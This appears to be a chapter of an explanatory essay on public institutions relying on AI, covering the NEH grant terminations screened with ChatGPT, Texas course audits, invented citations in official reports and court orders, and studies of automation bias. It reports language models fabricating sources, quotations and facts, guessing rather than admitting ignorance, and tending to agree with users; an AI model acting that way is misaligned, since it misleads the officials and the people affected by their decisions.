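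The words "at all" meant that any link to diversity, however weak, was enough for a "yes". Court records show that the chatbot answered "yes" for a museum in High Point, North Carolina, that wanted to replace its heating and air-conditioning system, on the grounds that better conditions for the collection would help bring it to diverse audiences. It also answered "yes" for a documentary about Jewish women who did slave labour during the Holocaust. The link between air conditioning and diversity is far-fetched but not false, so the answer fit the question, and a more capable model might have found more such links.

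The descriptions were another weakness, because applicants write them to appeal to a funder. A museum that needs a new boiler, for example, has reason to mention the school parties and immigrant families who visit. A reader with the whole application could see from the budget that nearly all the money was for the boiler, but a model given only the description could not.

The answer format made matters worse. A language model generates text one token at a time, so an explanation given after "Yes" is written to fit that answer. Unless the model had generated working text beforehand, the explanation came too late to affect the verdict. The 120-character limit left room for only about 20 words, though the average grant was worth roughly $70,000. The model also couldn't answer "unclear" or "only in passing", so the spreadsheet could list both a grant for diversity training and a grant for air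 conditioning as "yes".

An official could still have used the list as a starting point and read the flagged applications. The termination letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, then the NEH's acting chairman, who was responsible for overseeing its grants. But in an email among the court records, he told the DOGE employees that it was their decision whether to end the grants on the list, and they had relied on summaries, keywords and 20-word explanations.

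### What the court decided

The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and other scholarly organisations sued, as did a group of writers. In July 2025 the court suspended the terminations for the writers' proposed class of grant holders and ordered the NEH not to give their money to anyone else while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the court did not order the agency to pay the grants, because it believed only the Court of Federal Claims could do that.

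In May 2026 McMahon gave the plaintiffs summary judgment, ruling for them without a trial because the facts that mattered were not in real dispute. She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment because the government had singled out grants for the viewpoints it associated with them. She also held that they violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection and that DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants.

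McMahon rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reports that she wrote that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". In her view, using AI did not excuse presumptively unconstitutional conduct or allow the government to act as it pleased.

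The use of ChatGPT therefore made little difference to the law. McMahon did not rule that an agency may never screen grants with a chatbot, and the constitutional problem would have been much the same if two employees had reviewed the descriptions by hand. The ruling matters for delegation mainly because an agency that chooses a tool, writes its instructions and acts on the results cannot then deny responsibility for them.

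ChatGPT probably mattered more as evidence, because an official who asks a chatbot to apply a doubtful criterion may create a record that the other side can use in court. Employees who skim a thousand summaries may leave no record of why they marked each one. Here the plaintiffs could read the question and, beside many of the grants, an answer that linked the project to DEI.

The government appealed on 6 July 2026. ACLS told grant holders that the government still had to comply with the ruling during the appeal, and urged those eligible to file for reinstatement by 13 July. (The plaintiffs had separately appealed in August 2025 the parts of the July 2025 ruling that they had lost.) A higher court could still reverse the decision, or uphold it on narrower grounds that don't address who is responsible for ChatGPT's labels.

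### Counting courses on feminism at Texas A&M

In September 2025 Texas A&M University fired a professor after conservative outrage over a lesson on gender identity, and the university's president resigned. Officials said the problem was that the course did not match its catalogue description. The chancellor and regents of the Texas A&M System promised to audit courses at all 12 of its universities.

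According to emails obtained by The Texas Tribune, Korry Castillo, the system's chief strategy officer, tried out an AI tool for the audit on 25 September. She asked how many courses at one regional university discussed feminism. Each time she slightly reworded the question, she got a different number. Castillo wrote to colleagues that either the tool was learning from her earlier queries or "we need to fine tune our requests to get the best results".

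Her first guess is mostly wrong, because answering questions does not change a model. Earlier questions in the same chat could have affected the later answers, though. The numbers could also have differed because of random variation between runs, or because a search step passed different courses to the model. Or the questions may have meant different things, and different numbers could all have been right.

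Four invented courses show how easily this last case arises:

| Course | Uses the word | Gives it a class or more | Is mainly about it | Relates to it at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociology, with "feminist theory" in a list of ten topics | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Political thought, with a week on Mary Wollstonecraft | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Family law, with cases on sex discrimination | No | No | No | Yes |
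| Gender and society, with feminism throughout | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Courses on feminism** | **2** | **2** | **1** | **4** |

A reader who made no mistakes would return one, two or four courses, depending on the question. The two columns that total two don't list the same two courses, so matching totals don't show that the lists match. "Discuss feminism" could mean any of the four questions, and nobody can find the correct wording by fine-tuning until somebody decides what the audit is meant to find.

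Castillo could have separated these causes by sending one wording ten times, in a new chat each time, and comparing the lists of courses. If the lists differed, the tool was unstable. If they matched each time but changed when she reworded the question, somebody could have read the courses that had dropped out and checked whether the new wording excluded them.

The same approach can test the criterion. Two staff members could independently label the same 50 syllabuses. If they often disagree about which courses count, there is no agreed answer for the model to match, so using a better model won't solve the problem.

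### The officials' defence

James Hallmark, the system's vice chancellor for academic affairs, told the regents in November that "AI-assisted tools" would examine course data under "consistent, evidence-based criteria". Chris Bryan, the vice chancellor for communications, said that the tool was still being tested and that people, not software, would make any decisions about courses. The tool uses OpenAI's services through an existing subscription.

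Applying one written prompt to every syllabus is potentially fairer than letting twelve universities each decide what is objectionable. The testing was also useful, because Castillo found a fault before the audit depended on the tool, and she told her colleagues. Mark Schultz, the deputy chief information officer, acknowledged in reply that the tool carried "an inherent risk of inaccuracy", which training could reduce but probably not remove.

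The claim about consistent criteria is the hardest to reconcile with the records. Administrators discussed a specific search term only once in the emails, when Castillo searched for feminism. In another message, she said she would pass on search terms in person or by phone rather than by email, and the system did not give the Tribune its list of terms. Professors whose courses the system searches have no way to check whether the criteria are consistent.

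A list of terms would not be enough in any case, because the rules that the regents approved in November require a university president to sign off on any course that could be seen as advocating "race and gender ideology". A search can find courses that discuss race or gender, but it can't show whether they advocate anything. The phrase "could be seen as" also sets nearly as low a threshold as "at all" does in the NEH prompt.

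Bryan said that staff were checking whether prompts gave accurate, relevant and repeatable results, and how the tool responded to misleading prompts. Those are the right things to check, but when the Tribune asked whether the inaccuracies had been resolved, he described the tests without giving any results. The regents had also promised the audit before anyone knew how well the tool worked, which makes it awkward to conclude that it works badly. Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M who studies the ethics of technology, said that nobody had asked the faculty for advice, not even those on the university's AI council. Peterson opposed the audit but was "a little more open" to the tool, provided that the university did the necessary research first.

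The value of the promise that people will decide depends on what they read. Castillo told colleagues to prepare for about 20 employees to run hundreds of queries each semester. If a reviewer reads the whole syllabus of a flagged course and talks to the professor, a false alarm may do little harm beyond the worry it causes. If the reviewer reads only the tool's answer, the human decision adds little. Either way, nobody will review the courses that the tool missed, so two professors who teach the same material may be treated differently because only one used a word that the tool picked up.

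The emails show that the university system described its method to the regents as consistent within weeks of an internal test that suggested otherwise. They date from an early stage, and the tool may have worked better by the time staff used it in earnest. They do not show that Texas A&M cancelled or changed any course because of a wrong answer from the tool.

### Rewriting courses at Texas State

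Texas State University used AI after it had already chosen the courses. In October 2025 administrators flagged 280 courses and told faculty to revise titles, descriptions and learning outcomes that were not neutral. The flagged courses in the liberal arts college included Social Inequality, Freedom in America, Southwest in Film and Chinese-English Translation. A spokesman would not tell the Tribune how the university had picked the courses, so it is unknown whether AI was used to pick them.

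Texas State tried to define what it was screening for, which the NEH prompt did not do. Its guidance discouraged words such as "challenging", "dismantling" and "decolonizing", and learning outcomes that require a belief or activism, such as "value diversity". The title "Combating Racism in Healthcare" could become "Race and Public Health in America". Administrators then supplied a prompt to paste into an AI writing assistant along with the course materials. It instructed the chatbot to find language that signalled "advocacy, prescriptive conclusions, affective outcomes or ideological commitments", and to write three alternatives without it.

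This instruction is clearer, but it assumes that the description isn't neutral. As the Tribune describes it, the prompt doesn't give the chatbot the option of replying that a description is already neutral. A professor of translation who pastes in a harmless paragraph will probably get three rewrites anyway, and may take them as confirmation that something was wrong. The prompt also gives professors no place to explain their reasons. A nursing course may well aim to teach students to reduce racial gaps in care, and "prescriptive conclusions" are hard to avoid in a subject that trains people to do a job.

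Rewriting a course's description does not necessarily change the course. If a professor still teaches students how to combat racism in hospitals under the new title, students know less than before about what they are signing up for. That works against Texas A&M's stated purpose for its own audit, to make courses match their descriptions. If a university later screened the rewritten catalogue with a model, the results would mostly reflect how thoroughly the faculty had followed the wording guide.

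Faculty had until 10 December to finish, with a second review in January and the whole catalogue due by June. Aimee Villarreal, an anthropologist who leads the Texas State chapter of the American Association of University Professors, said that such revisions usually take longer and are led by faculty. A course that missed the deadline might be dropped from the spring schedule, and she thought this pressure may have led some colleagues to use the AI assistant. They could in principle ignore it, but an academic with several flagged courses and a few weeks to fix them had good reason to paste in the prompt and pick one of the three versions.

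### Whether the tools understand a course

The AI experts who spoke to the Tribune said such systems do not analyse or understand course content. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, said they repeatedly work out a likely next word, and that the output "is not based on reason or understanding or looking at information".

Chatbots do produce text by generating likely tokens, but predictions that they would therefore do badly have not held up well. A model given a syllabus does process it, and its answer depends on what the syllabus contains. Models have matched trained people at sorting consultation responses and qualified examiners at marking school exams, and have beaten physicians on difficult simulated diagnoses. Whether this amounts to understanding is a real philosophical question, but a university can measure how often a model and a professor agree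 about a syllabus without answering it. If asked, a current model could very likely distinguish a course that mentions feminism in passing from one devoted to it.

The experts' narrower points have held up better. Castillo found that small changes in wording can change the answer, and larger studies have measured this effect. Chris Gilliard of the Critical Internet Studies Institute added that users can push a model towards the answer they want, because its answers tend to agree with them. An official who expects to find ideology in a course and keeps asking until the tool flags some could end up with a list that looks like independent evidence.

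T. Philip Nichols, who studies technology in education at Baylor University, objected that a syllabus may not show how a teacher handles a topic. "Week 6: eugenics" could introduce a warning, a history or a defence, and a professor reading that line couldn't tell which any better than a chatbot could. A better model wouldn't solve this problem, because it can't recover what the document leaves out. To learn how somebody teaches week 6, a university has to ask the teacher or the students, or observe the class.

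### Accurate screening for a disputed policy

Suppose Texas A&M published a definition, the tool returned the same list every time, and professors who checked the list agreed that it contained exactly the courses the definition covers. The audit would then be reliable, but people who think regents should not decide how professors teach race and gender would still object to it. They might have even more to object to, because the rule would now reach every course that fits the definition.

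In January 2026, under the new rules on race and gender, Texas A&M told Peterson to remove readings from Plato's *Symposium* from an introductory course on moral issues or teach a different course. Peterson objected to the rules themselves. Even a perfect tool for finding discussions of gender would have returned the same readings, since Plato does discuss it there.

Texas Tech University also used AI to review course materials in 2026. In *New restrictions at Texas Tech are changing what professors can teach*, Vasquez (2026) reports that the university's rules have led to changes in course materials, accusations of censorship, faculty departures, student protests and a federal lawsuit. The suit is over the teaching restrictions, and a court could rule on them without deciding whether the AI had read any syllabus correctly.

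The two objections are easy to confuse because a ridiculous error attracts publicity. The air-conditioning grant is the example people remember from the NEH case, and it makes the whole exercise look incompetent. But a critic who relies on it in effect concedes that the terminations would have been acceptable if ChatGPT had flagged only grants that really concerned race or gender. McMahon's ruling on viewpoint protects those grants at least as much as the museum's grant. An argument based on errors also gets weaker with each new model.

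Supporters of a policy also have reason to care whether the tool is accurate. A regent who sincerely wants courses to match their descriptions is poorly served by a list that leaves out half the mismatches and includes a translation class. An exact definition would help that regent, but it could also lose the policy some support, which may explain why officials avoid writing one. People who disagree about what DEI is can all support defunding any grant that "relates to DEI", but some of them would object if the criterion were "any research about women or a minority", because it would then be clear what the government would stop funding.

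## Invented sources and facts in official documents

The humanities spreadsheet often gave absurd labels to real grants. Language models also invent sources, quotations and facts, and these fabrications are often called hallucinations. Suppose the appeals officer has decided to dismiss the student's appeal and asks the chatbot to "add a precedent". The chatbot may invent a ruling by the student ombudsman, with a date and case number. If the officer signs the letter, the student has to argue against a ruling that nobody can find.

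### Why a model invents a reference

Models learn the form of a reference from many examples, so they can generate a plausible surname, year, title and journal even when no publication has that combination. The separate parts are often real. In 2024 Alaska's education department posted a draft resolution on phones in schools that cited an article called "Banning mobile phones improves student performance". Route Fifty's *A top state official used AI to draft public policy* reports that the cited journal exists but the article does not, and that the web address in the citation led to "Sexualized Behaviors on Facebook".

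A model is more likely to get a reference right if the reference appeared often in its training data. In a 2025 study led by Jake Linardon at Deakin University in Australia, GPT-4o wrote literature reviews on three mental disorders, and 20% of its 176 references did not exist. The share was 6% for depression, which has a huge literature, and 28–29% for the other two disorders, which have smaller ones.

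Training can also reward guessing. Researchers led by Adam Kalai at OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores none. If tests deducted k points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability p of being right would score p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above k ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

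OpenAI's results for two of its 2025 models show how much the number of false answers can depend on how often a model declines to answer. On short factual questions, without web search, the models got similar shares right, 24% and 22%. The first declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while the second declined 52% and got 26% wrong.

The officer's request to "add a precedent" makes an invented precedent more likely, because it implies that a real one exists. Asking "Is there a precedent?" would at least allow the chatbot to answer "no".

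### What web search changes

A model with a search tool can receive the text of real pages before it answers. Copying a title from a page is much easier than reconstructing it from memory, and the user gets a link to check. But the model may answer without searching, or find nothing useful and answer anyway. It may also attach a real link to a claim that the page does not support, or repeat a fabrication that somebody else published.

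In 2025 journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers that four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, gave to questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, which coordinated the work, reported serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Developers have since replaced those models, so the rates are probably lower today.

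Nobody has a comparable rate for official documents. In the cases below, 5% to 69% of each document's references were wrong, but people counted the errors only in documents already under suspicion.

### Two South African policies and an Alaskan one

At least six of the 67 references in South Africa's 86-page draft National AI Policy were fictitious, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. Several people handled the draft before anyone noticed.

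The drafters could have caught the fake sources most easily. Two officials later acknowledged that ChatGPT had been used in the editing, which nobody had disclosed at the time. The communications department's internal reviewers had the next chance to catch the fakes, but the department relied on staff to declare their use of AI and had no system for checking what they submitted. The minister, Solly Malatsi, suggested that the department had assumed its contributors' professional integrity, and spoke of "a feeling of being misled" (EWN's *Malatsi says there’ll be consequences for those responsible*). He was later more direct about his own department's part, saying "We didn't interrogate the bibliography" (the headline of Whitehead, 2026).

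The Cabinet approved the draft AI policy for public comment on 25 March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April. Cabinet members presumably expected the department to have checked the references. On 24 April the civil rights group Article One wrote to Malatsi about problems in the draft, and the next day the news site News24 reported the fictitious references. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April and called unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation".

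A modest check would probably have revealed the problem. If six of 67 references are fake, someone who looks up ten at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one fake, and someone who looks up twenty has an 89% chance. Checking all 67 at two minutes each would take just over two hours.

The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told Parliament in May that the references came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair asked whether the Chilean document already contained the fake references, she would not confirm it because the investigation was still open. If it did, a drafter could have published invented references by copying them accurately from that document.

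The department suspended two officials as a precaution, which is not a finding of guilt. It also appointed seven unpaid outside experts to challenge the redraft and check its evidence. Malatsi accepted that the failure lay in the department's systems as well as its people. A government notice of 12 June then formally withdrew the draft (ITWeb (2026)). The department planned to publish a new draft in January 2027, but Whitehead reports that the date has slipped to March.

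South Africa's Cabinet approved a Department of Home Affairs white paper on citizenship and immigration that contained fake references. News24 found that 102 of the 148 were fake, according to allAfrica. Anyone who checked three at random would have had a 97% chance of finding a fake. The department's *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use* says that somebody seems to have generated the list after the text was written, since the text does not cite the references. The department suspended two senior officials, withdrew the list but kept the policy, and hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

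In Alaska, a spokesman wrote a resolution on phones in schools, and the education commissioner, Deena Bishop, put it into an AI tool to look for more sources. Four of the six citations in the posted version were false. Her department first called them "placeholders". Bishop said she had noticed the error and sent the state education board correct citations before it voted, but Route Fifty reports that the corrected version still contained a fictitious study.

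### Reports that governments buy

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited nonexistent academic papers and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Newsday (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, alerted the media. The report had attributed one of the invented books to a law professor at his university.

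Deloitte's staff had the first chance to catch the errors. In a letter released as the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025), the firm said its team had finished the review before using AI for "publishing related tasks". The team gave a model the source list and draft citations and asked it to complete the citations in the right style. It also used a model to shorten a summary of a court case. A model told to complete a citation will fill any gap with something plausible, even though the task sounds clerical. One of the tools ran on GPT-4o, the model in the Deakin study.

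This account explains an invented book less well than a wrong volume number, because the team said it had supplied the full source list. The firm's explanations of its checks are also hard to reconcile. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the output and missed some errors. In October its chief executive apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)).

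The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, could also have caught the errors before it published the report. It had paid for independent expertise and seems to have trusted the footnotes without checking them. When a journalist asked about the errors, the department forwarded the questions to Deloitte and wanted an answer by the end of the day. Deloitte eventually refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

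Deloitte also wrote a 526-page, $1.2 million healthcare report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The report became public in May 2025, and in November a local news site, The Independent, reported that it contained fake citations. Deloitte corrected and reissued it. iAfrica, a technology news site, reports that the government's tender documents now require bidders to disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning" and allow the government to assess AI risks before or after it awards a contract.

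Such a clause helps the client decide what to check, but a bidder can disclose only the uses of AI that it already plans. In Australia, Deloitte had proposed AI tools to the employment department, which agreed to one for analysing computer code. The citation errors arose at the end of the project, in a task that the team apparently regarded as formatting. The right to assess risks after the award is therefore probably more useful than the disclosure requirement, provided that the government uses it.

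Specialist institutions make the same mistake. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German public university, found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in a 2025 threat report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were wrong. ENISA admitted that two of its reports contained AI-invented sources. Chiara Gallese, who studies AI law, blamed the lack of a mandatory verification step. Because only about 5% of the footnotes were wrong, a reader who checked a few would usually find no errors.

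### The football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, through which the police and others advise the city council on public events, decided to bar fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. Their written report for the group stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. A member of the force told the chief inspector of constabulary that the claim came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination" (Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*).

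The invented match did not cause the original ban, because the group made its decision on 16 October and the match first appeared in the report for a further meeting on 24 October. But the later meeting was supposed to consider the matter afresh, and other AI material had reached the group before the ban. On 9 October the group's chair asked the police for a clearer rationale. A senior officer replied by letter the next day with claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024, including that "people were thrown into the river". The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs, found that some of the letter's claims came from an AI search.

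The Dutch police told inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had ended up in a canal. The MPs, who relied partly on confidential evidence, do not separate Copilot's errors from the officers'. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October and attributed only one, the invented match, to AI. He concluded that the force had looked for evidence that fitted its view of the fans, so banning Copilot alone would not have fixed the report.

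Several people could have stopped the false claims. The employee who ran the searches could have looked up the fixture. The commander who wrote the report did not involve the officer in charge of intelligence, and some of the material never went through the intelligence unit. Senior officers approved the report. The advisory group could have compared the account of Amsterdam with public Dutch reports, but the MPs found that the group had not challenged the police enough. According to The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, an ethics panel had questioned the force about its use of AI weeks earlier.

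The force then took until January to explain the error correctly. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs on 1 December that it came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. On 12 January he wrote to correct this and apologise. The MPs accepted that he had not meant to mislead them, but by 6 January others in the force already knew about Copilot's role.

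Guildford retired that month, and his acting successor suspended use of Copilot (The JC). In August the police watchdog announced it was investigating Guildford, three other officers and the employee, who allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings (IOPC (2026)). It has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

### Court orders and use-of-force reports

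In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders that contained false quotations. Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers pointed out that his opinion misstated the outcomes of three cases and attributed quotations to rulings that did not contain them. Henry Wingate in Mississippi had paused a state law against diversity programmes in schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

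In October both judges explained the errors to Senator Charles Grassley. An intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT against the judge's rules, and a law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. Both drafts had gone out before the usual review. The judges were the last people who could have caught the fabrications, but they signed the drafts as court orders.

Immigration agents in the Chicago area used ChatGPT to write reports justifying their use of force. In a footnote to a 223-page opinion, Judge Sara Ellis described a body-camera video in which an agent gave ChatGPT a brief one-sentence description and several images and asked it to compile a narrative. She wrote that this "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports" (Lauer, 2025, *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports,’*).

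Courts judge force largely from the perspective of the officer at the scene, so a use-of-force report has to record what the agent saw and thought. ChatGPT had no access to either. It could only generate what officers typically write about such scenes, which tends to sound reasonable because most use-of-force reports are written to sound that way. A supervisor who had not been there could not have told from the text alone which details the agent had witnessed.

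### Who found the errors

| Document | Who exposed the error | How soon | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's AI policy | Civil rights group and News24 | Two weeks | Withdrawal, two suspensions, new draft due in 2027 |
| South Africa's immigration white paper | News24 | Soon after Cabinet approval | Reference list withdrawn, two suspensions |
| Alaska's phone resolution | Local reporters; Bishop says she noticed first | Same month | New citations; the board adopted the resolution |
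| Deloitte, Australia | Welfare law researcher | Seven weeks | Corrected report, partial refund |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | Local news site | About six months | Corrected report, disclosure clause |
| ENISA's threat report | University researchers | After publication | ENISA admitted the errors |
| West Midlands Police report | Journalists, MPs and inspectors | Five weeks for the match, eleven for Copilot's role | Copilot suspended, five people under investigation |
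| Two US court orders | Lawyers in the cases | Days to three weeks | Orders withdrawn |
| Use-of-force reports | Federal judge | During a lawsuit | Criticism in a footnote |

Except possibly for Bishop, the people who exposed these errors were outsiders who had not drafted or approved the documents. They had the time and a reason to check, and several knew the subject well. The consequences depended more on publicity than on the harm an error could do. South Africa suspended four officials over reference lists, while the agent who had ChatGPT describe his use of force has so far only been mentioned in a footnote.

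### Errors that nobody can look up

People discovered almost all these cases by checking a statement against a public record, such as a journal's contents page, a fixture list or a court ruling. Some documents contain even plainer evidence. *The Washington Post* found that some web addresses in a May 2025 Trump administration report on children's health contained a marker that ChatGPT typically adds to its citations.

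The invented ombudsman ruling in the officer's draft is the same kind of error, and the student could expose it by asking the ombudsman. If the chatbot had invented a sentence from the department's reply, such as "the student was offered an extension in April", a journalist could not check it without the file, and the officer who has the file trusts the draft. The student might object that there was no offer, but would then be disputing the university's account of its own records. An omitted email or a misread medical letter is even harder to detect, because the decision contains no false source.

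The known cases are a poor guide to which errors are common. Invented references and policy documents dominate the list partly because governments publish policy documents and outsiders can find the invented references in them. Universities do not publish appeal decisions with the files attached, so the absence of scandals about appeals is weak evidence that those decisions are accurate.

Better models may make unchecked documents harder to spot. Outsiders have been able to treat a wrong reference as a sign that nobody checked the rest of a document. As search tools make references more reliable, outsiders will lose that sign, even if the model still misreads some of its sources. Other errors may well become rarer too, but an institution would have to measure them to know.

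### Whether the findings were unaffected

Institutions caught with fabricated sources usually say that the substance of the document still stands. The Australian employment department said that the substance and recommendations of Deloitte's review had not changed. Home Affairs said its policy was "not materially affected". Guildford conceded that the West Ham claim was wrong but stood by "the key tenets" of the police report (The JC).

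The reply can be true, because a conclusion may rest on evidence unrelated to a bad footnote. Home Affairs has a fair argument that references the text never cited cannot have shaped it. But that argument also undermines the impression, created by the list of 148 references, that the policy rested on a body of research. The department now defends the policy by pointing to consultation and cooperation between departments instead.

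If Deloitte used AI on citations only after finishing its analysis, the false citations cannot have produced its recommendations. A critic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) rejected this defence because "the core analysis was done by an AI". That claim goes further than the released letter, which describes an AI tool that supported the analysis of the code, with the department's consent. Neither the invented books nor their correction shows whether this analysis was right, and Deloitte itself reviewed the report after making the errors.

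Correcting an invented citation can go wrong, as it did in Alaska. The resolution claimed that students in schools with phone restrictions had less stress and higher achievement, and cited a fictitious study. The department kept the claim in the corrected version and looked for another source to support it. The study it linked to looked at mental health rather than academic results.

The Birmingham case is harder to judge. The police had real intelligence of a high risk of disorder, including threats against Maccabi fans, so the advisory group might have banned the fans anyway. But the false claims all made the fans look more dangerous, and there is no way to know what the group would have decided without them.

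A university that cited an invented ruling when rejecting a student's appeal could say that the appeal would have failed anyway. To check this, it would have to remove the ruling and the first decision from the file and give the file to someone who had seen neither.

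## Why reviewers accept wrong AI output

Having a person make the final decision protects against AI errors only as far as that person is likely to notice them. Two American judges signed orders with false quotations in them, and senior police officers in Birmingham approved a report about a match that never took place. Yet institutions answer most objections to delegation by saying that a person decides, as Texas A&M did about its course audit and a British minister did about asylum summaries.

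Suppose the appeals officer receives a chatbot's two-page draft dismissing an appeal, and eleven more drafts are waiting. The draft takes five minutes to read, while the ninety-page file would take most of a morning, which is the time the office adopted the chatbot to save. The draft is clear and consistent but omits the email on page 63. An officer who reads only the draft has no independent view of the file to compare it with.

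Several separate mechanisms can lead that officer to sign, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. It leads to errors of omission, where the officer misses the email because the draft left it out, and errors of commission, where the officer has seen the email and still signs a draft that says the student told nobody. Okumura, reviewing older research from aviation, medicine and the military, notes that people skip checks most often when they are busy with other tasks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when the evidence shows it is more accurate than human judgement.

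Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no automation bias in the best-known experiments on public-sector decisions. In their three studies in the Netherlands, published in 2023, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were given a prediction from an algorithm, and others were given one from a human expert. The 605 participants in the first study were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

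The second study, with 904 participants, had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. The effect was about as strong when the advice came from the human expert as when it came from the algorithm.

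Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They again found no automation bias, but the selective adherence did not replicate. The study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the effect may not hold among civil servants.

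The studies that found no automation bias compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a person, so they would not have detected people who trust both too much. For example, an officer might accept a draft that wrongly rejects a student's appeal as readily from a chatbot as from a colleague. The officer would show no automation bias by this test, even though the student would lose the appeal because of the error.

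Dutch researchers also tested a mock algorithm on 124 street-level police officers. The officers tended to trust its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement, rather than following it blindly. Explaining how the algorithm had reached its advice did not change this. Such officers would catch some of the algorithm's errors, but would be least likely to catch an error when they had made the same one themselves.

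*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examines real casework at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where a technical fault had caused the screening tool described earlier to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had other information about the family, including what the caller had said. An appeals officer who reads only the chatbot's draft has no other information to check it against.

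### Doctors who received wrong advice

Most of the experiments on how professionals handle wrong advice from a language model come from medicine.

In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers randomly chose half of the doctors and put errors into the recommendations for three of their six cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Because only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

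The comparison group received error-free advice, so the trial measured how much worse people did with bad advice than with good advice. It did not show how either group would have done without advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answer 16 questions each without help. The doctors then saw a model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

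The sources also seem to have led doctors to give up correct answers. Each doctor rated whether the cited sources supported the model's answer. In cases where the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the sources may not have caused the whole difference, because a doctor who was already half persuaded may have rated a source generously.

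The finding complicates the popular remedy of adding page references. Officials in the Home Office's asylum pilot wanted references so they could check summaries quickly. References can help an officer catch an error if the officer reads the cited page properly. But an officer who only glances at the page and sees that it covers the right subject may end up more confident in a wrong claim than if the summary had given no reference.

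Reviewers can also fail to use good advice. In a 2024 trial led by Ethan Goh at Stanford, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises several such trials, reports that GPT-4 improved doctors' scores in a later trial on managing patients' care, but the doctors who used it took longer. Trials that plant errors in a model's advice to lawyers, teachers or caseworkers are much rarer, so the size of these effects in an appeals office is uncertain.

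### Anchoring on the first answer

The first answer a person sees tends to pull their final judgement towards it, even if they then consider the evidence. This effect, called anchoring, does not require any trust in the source. In a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues, German legal professionals rolled a pair of loaded dice to set the prosecutor's demand in a fictional shoplifting case, then chose a sentence. Those who rolled a high number gave about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a low one.

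For the appeals officer, reading the whole file after the draft therefore differs from reading it before. "Not coping since March" could be a report of illness or a complaint about workload. An officer who hasn't seen the draft has to decide which, but one who has just read that the student never reported an illness will more easily take it as a complaint.

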